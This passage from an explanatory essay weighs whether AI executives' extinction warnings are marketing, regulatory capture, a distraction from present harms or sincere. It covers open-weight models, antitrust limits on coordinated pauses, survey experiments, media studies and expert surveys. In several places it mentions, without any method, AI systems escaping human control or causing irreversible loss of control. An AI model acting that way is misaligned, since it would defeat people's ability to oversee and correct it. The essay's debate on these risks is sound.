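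Anyone who holds this theory also has to explain which rivals Anthropic would want to drive out. OpenAI and Google could pay any plausible compliance bill. Many AI companies with revenue of $100 million don't train frontier models. They buy access to one from a large developer and build a product on it, so a rule that put them out of business would cost Anthropic money.

### Open-weight models

The rivals who fit the theory best are the developers of open-weight models, the ones Ng and LeCun had in mind. These developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it without paying them. Each open-weight model holds down the price that a company like Anthropic can charge for a closed model.

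A revenue exemption offers open-weight models little protection, because many of the strongest come from large companies, such as Meta and the Chinese technology groups, whose revenue is far above any likely threshold. A law might also require developers to watch for misuse, cut off dangerous users or withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. An open-weight developer cannot do these things once others have downloaded the weights, whereas Anthropic can because every request passes through computers that it controls.

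The small rival in the invented example would then face higher costs despite its exemption from the law. Suppose it spends $4 million a year running an open-weight model on rented computers, and a closed model would cost it $16 million. If the open model disappears, its costs rise by $12 million, or 12% of its revenue, and the $16 million goes to one of the large developers. Stigler had this sort of effect in mind when he put power over substitutes on his list.

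Critics of Anthropic increasingly make the charge in this form. Charles Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for Blaze Media, calls open-weight AI the company's "worst nightmare". He extends the charge to Amodei's campaign to limit exports of advanced chips to China, which would make an essential input scarcer for some of the leading open-weight developers. Erickson thinks Meta is the most exposed competitor. He puts its open models about four months behind the best closed ones and expects the gap to close unless Washington preserves it.

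Amodei thinks good rules would leave room for open-weight models while addressing the specific risks they bring. He supports testing these models as they approach the frontier. He doubts that they spread power as widely as their supporters believe, because whoever owns the most computers can still do the most with the models.

On open models, the sincere and self-interested explanations predict almost the same behaviour. Nobody can recall published weights, which makes a monitoring rule impossible to obey and is also why somebody who feared an engineered pandemic would want one. Anthropic's support for limits on open models would therefore be poor evidence of its motives. The details of a limit would be better evidence, such as whether it applied only to models that had failed a test for a particular danger, or to every open model above a certain size regardless of what it could do.

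### When competitors agree to slow down

In September, Amodei proposed that the large developers restrain themselves together. Sacks, like Aidan Gomez, called this a cartel, which is a different form of the capture charge. In a post that Erickson's column quotes, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government must set antitrust law aside for them to form a cartel.

In an ordinary cartel, competitors agree to produce less so that they can all charge more. AI developers could also gain by all spending less. If two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, largely because the other does, both could cut their spending to $5 billion without either falling behind. Their investors would benefit from the savings, but customers would get a worse model than they would have had.

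In June, Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, set out the legal position in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

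The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, other developers hear of this and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the others may not follow. If all of them sign a contract to stop, a court could find it illegal per se. Having each company sign separately with a common auditor falls in between. Commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

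A safety justification may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risk, because that risk falls on people who never bought the product. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

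In an earlier Lawfare article, he argued that federal agencies could ease the problem by announcing they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross a stated threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies may also lobby for such a law together. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to attempts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to hurt a competitor.

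Erickson considers Amodei's request for government help the best evidence that Sacks is right, because the head of a dominant company wants officials present to make an otherwise illegal conversation legal. But Amodei would need the same help if he cared only about safety, because the Sherman Act has no exception for good intentions. We would therefore expect the request under either theory.

The case for an agreement on safety grounds has the same structure as the case for a cartel. Each developer may think itself more careful than its competitors and keep going for fear that a less careful one will win. A company that stops alone hands over the lead. Anthropic made this point in June when it offered to slow down if others verifiably did so too. Felstead accepts this reasoning and calls a coordinated pause possibly the most valuable safety measure the industry has. Verification would help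 sustain either kind of agreement. Stigler argued in a 1964 paper on oligopoly that cartels tend to break down because members can't tell who is cheating, and outside evaluators based in every company would be well placed to tell them.

One way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is by how it treats competitors outside it. A cartel can't leave outsiders free to catch up, because they would take the customers it gives up. Amodei says Anthropic's preferred version of an agreement would restrain only the very best models and leave everyone behind them alone, which would shrink the leaders' advantage. But safety would also require the followers to slow down once they reached the frontier, so an agreement could favour challengers at first and bind them later.

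The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November is narrower than an agreement on output. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to Freedom Bunker, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help build the next one. The wait wouldn't in itself stop the company from selling the new model or cutting its price, although it would slow the arrival of later ones. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so whoever is ahead could lose most of the lead.

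Karpf would rather the industry didn't police itself at all. Amodei models his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, but Karpf notes that those supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks that ignore them. His objection matters for competition as much as for safety, because companies that decide when a slowdown starts and ends can time it to suit their finances. Felstead wants the law to permit some coordination, but only through a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. An agreement to fix prices or divide up customers would not meet that standard, because neither makes a model safer.

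## The view that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Rules about discrimination, working conditions, copyright or surveillance would bind AI products already on sale, while a rule about systems that escape human control would mostly bind models that don't exist yet. Critics who work on present harms suspect that company heads talk about extinction for this reason. On their account, a company benefits, even without new laws in its favour, if lawmakers, journalists and funders spend so long on a hypothetical catastrophe that they never address the damage AI is already doing. It also benefits, they argue, if those groups conclude that only the people who built the technology can contain it.

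### Where the complaint comes from

The complaint predates ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in Nature that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from systems already in use. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought superintelligence was easy to talk about because Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark had written such vivid stories about it, but that this did not show where the greatest risk lay.

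This view became the subject of a public quarrel after the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models, answered the letter with Emily Bender and two other co-authors of that paper. They wanted regulators to deal with companies that were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that at a conference that June, Gebru called the talk of existential threat a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI.

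In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres added an explanation of where such talk comes from. They argued in the journal First Monday that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence descends from a cluster of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They wrote that adherents of these ideologies evade accountability by speaking of "safety" and of benefiting humanity while they build systems that harm marginalised groups. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying about the danger, because a person who sincerely thinks about the distant future may pay little attention to present harms such as wrongful arrests.

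In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, criticise the calculations behind longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth ten million lives on paper, so it counts for more than a reform that protects a million job applicants from a biased hiring program. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities are only experts' opinions. They also think the method favours simple chains of events over complicated ones, such as human rights violations that erode democracy until governments can't cooperate against any threat.

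Their objection is a good one against anybody whose argument depends on counting future people, but many of those giving the warnings don't need that argument. Amodei writes about the next six to twelve months, and Paul Christiano about the next six. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) wrote *Views on AI aren't binary*, a guide to the quarrel, in the hope of calming it. They accept that extinction talk has commercial value whether or not the danger is real. They say its benefits include letting companies avoid pressing questions about copyright and surveillance, and appear to call for regulation while escaping it for their less spectacular products. They add that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote the companies' interests by accident. They also quote Bender's explanation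 that the rich worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

### AlgorithmWatch's before and after

Most versions of the charge describe only an incentive. Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, tries to show in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the strategy worked. He contrasts AI companies with the tobacco firms that answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead talk about a bigger harm in the future. When they began doing this in 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act.

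Kayser-Bril's evidence is a change in official language. He writes that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. According to Kayser-Bril, she praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within a few months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

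The American half needs a correction. Kayser-Bril identifies his documents only by year, but the best-known one from 2016 is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report. Its authors did mention extinction. They described a "dystopian vision" in which people lost control to superintelligent machines and were "extinct at worst", and noted that some influential industry leaders had drawn attention to such fears. They then concluded that long-term concerns of this kind "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the passage. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that had been warning about superintelligence for years.)

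The passage partly supports Kayser-Bril, since such a brief dismissal from a head of government would have seemed strange in late 2023. But it makes his causal claim harder to defend. Musk and others had already issued their warnings by 2016, and the White House had heard them, but policy did not change. Something else must have changed by 2023, and the obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which gave politicians their first direct experience of a machine that could hold a conversation. Its abilities may have made both executives and politicians more worried at the same time.

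The European half is weaker, because von der Leyen quoted the warning to argue for more regulation. In her *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* she also urged lawmakers to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. A few days earlier, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, she had called it "telling" that even the makers of AI were asking political leaders to regulate. Her proposal for a global panel on AI fits the critics' account best. ANSA (2023) reported that she wanted technology firms to sit on it alongside scientists and independent experts, which treats the companies as guardians, though not as the only ones.

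The Act is a better test than the speech because it shows what lawmakers did. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no ban on reading employees' emotions or on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and no requirement that developers disclose anything about copyrighted training material. The European Parliament voted to add all three in June 2023, two weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, and versions of them survived into the law adopted in 2024. That law also included new duties for models that pose "systemic risk", so lawmakers added rules on present and future harms together. The Commission's main proposal to weaken the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its stated purpose was to reduce the burden on business.

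Kayser-Bril also offers a precedent, saying that Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, in 2013 to stop a high-speed railway in California. But the state began building the railway in 2015. He thinks AI executives probably just saw how powerful the story was and pushed it, and that a secret meeting in 2023 is unlikely. His title suggests a stronger claim. His account is also hard to distinguish from one in which the executives said what they thought and the press found it exciting.

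### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics had mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, and set it out formally so that they could examine it. Their version runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and (d) political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
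2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise, and Swoboda and colleagues mainly dispute the first. They accept some of what it describes but deny that extinction talk is the cause. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down.

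On (c), the paper cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. This is weak evidence, because a company in the middle of a scandal can't choose which issue to talk about. On (d), it cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is now dated, since Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier AI law, a year later. But within weeks he also signed a law to protect children and other users of companion chatbots.

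Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, and that a rule aimed at present harm may reduce the danger of catastrophe too. Three years earlier, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had similarly argued that the political and social damage from existing systems can magnify other threats to humanity's survival. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction talk could cause some distraction. Money spent on cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing to stop a system from escaping control, so a funder who cares about both still has to choose.

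Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The analysis has a weakness unrelated to his job, which is that its first premise joins four claims and fails if any one of them is false, even though a critic needs only one to be true. A critic who showed that legislators had dropped a bill on hiring algorithms to make room for one on extinction would have a good argument even if investment hadn't changed. Swoboda and colleagues also point to steady or rising public interest in AI ethics, but interest might have risen faster without competition from talk of extinction.

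### What extinction headlines do to readers

The psychological part of the argument is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and they balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

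In each study the researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

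In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second study asked instead how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, because the researchers had realised that "capability" might mix the two. The third asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant when this value is below 0.05.

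| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
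| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one did. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The fall didn't recur in the larger third study. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 there is unlikely. But the two studies differed in design. In the second, half of the participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

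In every group of the third study, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Reading five alarming headlines slightly raised their concern about extinction but did not change this ranking.

The experiments count against distraction in individuals, but they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, goes further and treats the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

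On a rating scale, a participant can give both extinction and discrimination a nine, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings has to leave something out. The experiments also did not expose anyone to years of coverage or to a chief executive in person. Kayser-Bril's claim is about politicians who meet such executives, and the experiments did not study them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction talk could slow regulation without distracting anyone from present harms, because campaigners would be using their opportunities on a message that moves few people to act.

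### What newsrooms, legislatures and funders pay attention to

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of them. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13%, nearly twice the figure for existential risk, and privacy in slightly more than 13%. Environmental harm came last, at 1.86%.

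These figures suggest that the press hasn't forgotten present harms, but they have limits. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the articles and found that it put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. They left out the concentration of power, one of Gebru's main concerns, because the model was bad at recognising it. An article on the front page also counts the same as one on page twelve. And because the figures cover the whole period together, they can't show whether any topic's share fell after the warnings of 2023.

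Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) do follow the debate over time in *Setting the AI Agenda*, though on a much smaller scale. They searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three academics judged that the main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk in 31 of them, a hypothetical or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32. After ChatGPT came out, pieces about near-term risk increased more than pieces about long-term risk, the reverse of what the distraction argument implies.

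The authorship fits the theory just as poorly. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and people from industry wrote one alone and two with academics. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces and never argued about long-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written an article whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, so a colleague classified it. Sweden has no frontier developer of its own, so the debate in Washington may look different.

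Articles about discrimination could also have reached more people even if they became a smaller share of AI coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more cautious, even alarmist, after November 2022, but also that it grew so much that almost any AI-related subject got more space than before.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count of parliamentary debates, so the evidence on legislatures comes from single cases. Müller and Spielkamp cite one from the United States. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on catastrophic risk, funded a fellowship that placed a specialist in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to lawmakers, but of the nine forums the four senators held in the autumn of 2023, one dealt with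 alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The law on AI harms that Congress passed in 2025 concerned intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

The critics have more evidence from Britain. The government built its AI Safety Summit of November 2023 around frontier risks, and more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions complained in an open letter that it had shut out the people AI already affected. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An official body with a limited budget thus chose between kinds of harm, but it didn't choose extinction over everything else, since its new priorities included fraud and child abuse. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural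 imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

AI companies can't rely on distraction to protect them from copyright claims, because authors can sue without the public's attention. Anthropic, which had said more about catastrophe than most AI companies, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had built up a library of pirated books.

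A trade-off seems most likely in funding, since a donor can't spend the same dollar twice. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. To show that this took money from work on present harms, they would also need to know where the money would have gone instead. A foundation that chose AI safety because it feared extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics or malaria, and never have considered grants to investigate hiring software.

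## The view that the warnings are sincere

A warning can be useful to an AI company even if nobody devised it for that purpose. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the record shows that nobody did, and calls the marketing, capture and distraction theories all "clearly false". The journalist Garrison Lovely reached much the same conclusion in late 2024, but he was more sympathetic to the sceptics. He thought people had reason to distrust executives who warn about AI while doing everything they can to speed it up. Alexander's and Lovely's arguments don't depend on one another, and some are much stronger than others.

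### What the executives said before they ran AI companies

Amodei's record best supports this view. On October 27, 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI to discuss the institute's strategy. MIRI (2014) lists him as a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), opens with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell saying that he often talked with Amodei and a graduate student, Jacob Steinhardt, about how bad MIRI's strategy was. So Amodei already had opinions about how to deal with superintelligence before he had a job in the industry.

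By July 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI, then a non-profit with no product to sell. He told the careers podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, in a two-person team with Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. Nine years later, an agreement between developers became the second step of his plan for pacing the frontier. Critics who call that plan a cartel have to explain why he wanted something like it before he had a market share to protect.

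According to an April 2026 New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei also tried to act on the idea inside OpenAI. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as the organisation's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

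This account rests only on Hedley's memory of an old meeting, and he has since publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. But the conduct he describes was private, with no customer or senator to impress, so it is better evidence of belief than a public statement. The organisation's president would presumably have known if talk of catastrophe was a fundraising device, and he apparently saw it as a distraction from fundraising. The episode also makes it hard to say what "OpenAI" believed, since two of its senior people wanted such different things.

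The early statements by Altman and Musk are weaker evidence of sincerity. Musk already owned shares in AI companies in 2014, and Altman published his blog post on machine intelligence only ten months before the two of them launched OpenAI, which they justified entirely by the danger. That gap is too short to rule out that they meant the warnings to build support for OpenAI. Lovely still thinks that what the founders said a decade ago was probably close to what they believed. He once asked an employee of a leading developer, who had discussed extinction with the founders in private, whether they took it seriously. The employee answered that it was usually "quite a genuine concern".

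A chief executive may have sincerely held a belief for years, but that does not explain why he chooses to emphasise it now. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, said in an interview that November that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and left extinction out of a long essay on the future in 2024. Amodei wrote 14,000 words in October 2024 about how well things could go, but by 2026 he was writing mostly about the dangers. If his fear has been roughly constant since 2013, something else must account for the change. He attributes it to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack of 2026. Lovely, writing before either happened, thought that investors, lawyers and regulators had pushed both men towards optimism as their companies grew.

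### Experts with no company to promote

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His leading examples are Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander writes that neither man had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade until he resigned in 2023. Christiano's ties to the industry also complicate the argument. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him on the "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He now sits on OpenAI's board. Alexander points out that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

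The views of a few famous people can't establish what the field thinks. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

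The best-known question is about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 answers. The question sets no deadline, and it also covers a world in which people survive but permanently lose power.

| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
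|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings pooled |

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with several colleagues, published the 2023 results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research.

People who fear AI may be keener to answer questions about it, which would bias the survey results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to reduce this bias and calls the method much stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 26% instead of 51%. That would still be a large share of specialists who see a serious chance of disaster in their own field. Self-selection can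 distort such answers, however. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the talks began.

The estimates are also fragile. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. On policy, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years and 34% preferred slower progress. More were very concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). In a different survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because people can take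 a 10% risk seriously and still worry about something else most of the time.

"Just as concerned" therefore overstates how far the outsiders agree with the companies. They support the general claim that AI could end in catastrophe, but most do not share the companies' view of how soon that could happen. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel made those forecasts before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026, so its members may since have changed their minds.

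Agreement among outsiders helps to show whether the warnings are true, not why an executive gives them. The survey still gives Amodei's defenders some support, because if thousands of academics hold a belief without a frontier developer paying them, we don't need money to explain why an executive holds it too. AI professors do gain students and grants when their subject seems important, but their stake is much smaller than a founder's.

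### Staff who gave up money to speak

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that is credible because a speaker who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He may be sincere, but he still has his job, so his warning does not appear to be a costly signal.

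Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign the company's agreement not to criticise it. In May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back shares from people who refused to sign, but he had no such assurance when he made his decision. He went on to start a non-profit that warns about AI. Others have since left AI companies, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought AI was already moving too fast.

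These departures are strong evidence that the people who left believe what they say. They are much weaker evidence about those who stayed, who have different information and far more to lose. An employee's decision to give up a job at Altman's company doesn't establish that Altman himself is sincere. A costly signal from executives themselves, such as delaying a profitable model, would be better evidence of what they believe.

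Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies that wanted to spread warnings of extinction for profit would not censor the staff who believe them most. He writes that current employees rarely discuss extinction in public because their companies discourage it, mainly through cultural pressure, and that Anthropic's staff sometimes lack permission. This is a good objection to the crudest version of the marketing theory. It is weaker against a subtler version, in which a company might welcome a warning from its chief executive that ends with a plan but fear one from an engineer who says that nobody is in control. Most companies also try to stop their staff from talking to reporters about any subject.

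### Companies that play the danger down

Lovely reasoned that if frightening people were good business, the whole industry would do it. He reviewed public statements by leaders of the largest technology companies and found that, of those then in charge, only Musk had said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence.

| Company | What its leaders have said | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei warns of catastrophe and wants slower progress | Its own AI models |
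| OpenAI | Altman warned of extinction in 2015 and signed the 2023 statement, then became more optimistic; in 2026 he backed slower progress | Its own AI models |
| Google | Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, signed the 2023 statement | Advertising and cloud computing |
| Microsoft | Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up"; his chief technology officer signed the statement | Software and cloud computing |
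| Amazon | Its founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that fears of an AI overlord were overhyped | Retail and cloud computing |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Huang said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology | Chips |

Zuckerberg seems to have thought the warnings were bad for business. Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and brought several of Facebook's AI researchers, hoping to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

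This refutes the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the danger. It doesn't show that the companies that do warn are sincere, because they are in a different market. Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on the belief that frontier models will transform the world, whereas Meta can sell advertising whether or not they do. Microsoft and Amazon have also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, so they would share in any profit from the warnings without having to issue any themselves.

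The same pattern would appear if everyone were honest. People who think AI will be overwhelmingly powerful are the most likely to found a company devoted entirely to it, and also the most likely to fear it. Comparing companies therefore can't separate these explanations. Following one person as their commercial interests change is more informative. LeCun dismissed the danger at Meta and still does as head of his own start-up. Amodei already feared it when he was a biophysicist, and he fears it now as a chief executive. Altman's public emphasis has changed much more, and his views are the hardest of the three to judge.

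### Whether anyone would plan it this way

Alexander adds that such plots "would be incredibly dumb". This argument has considerable merit, because the companies are bitter rivals and faking the danger would require the silence of thousands of employees, including those who resigned in disgust. The people who leave accuse the companies of the opposite. Coxon, for example, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were playing down how powerful their systems would become.

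The plan would also put the business at risk. In polling that Mowshowitz collected in the autumn of 2026, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action. An executive who wanted lighter regulation, or just customers, could have chosen a safer message.

But most of the serious critics, including Kayser-Bril and Serazio, don't allege a plot. Their argument only requires an executive to notice that a certain kind of speech gets a good reception and give it again. A bad result doesn't rule out this kind of calculation either, since companies often misjudge the public. A warning that looked clever in 2023, when it brought invitations and few demands, could have become a liability by 2026.

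### Beliefs that pay

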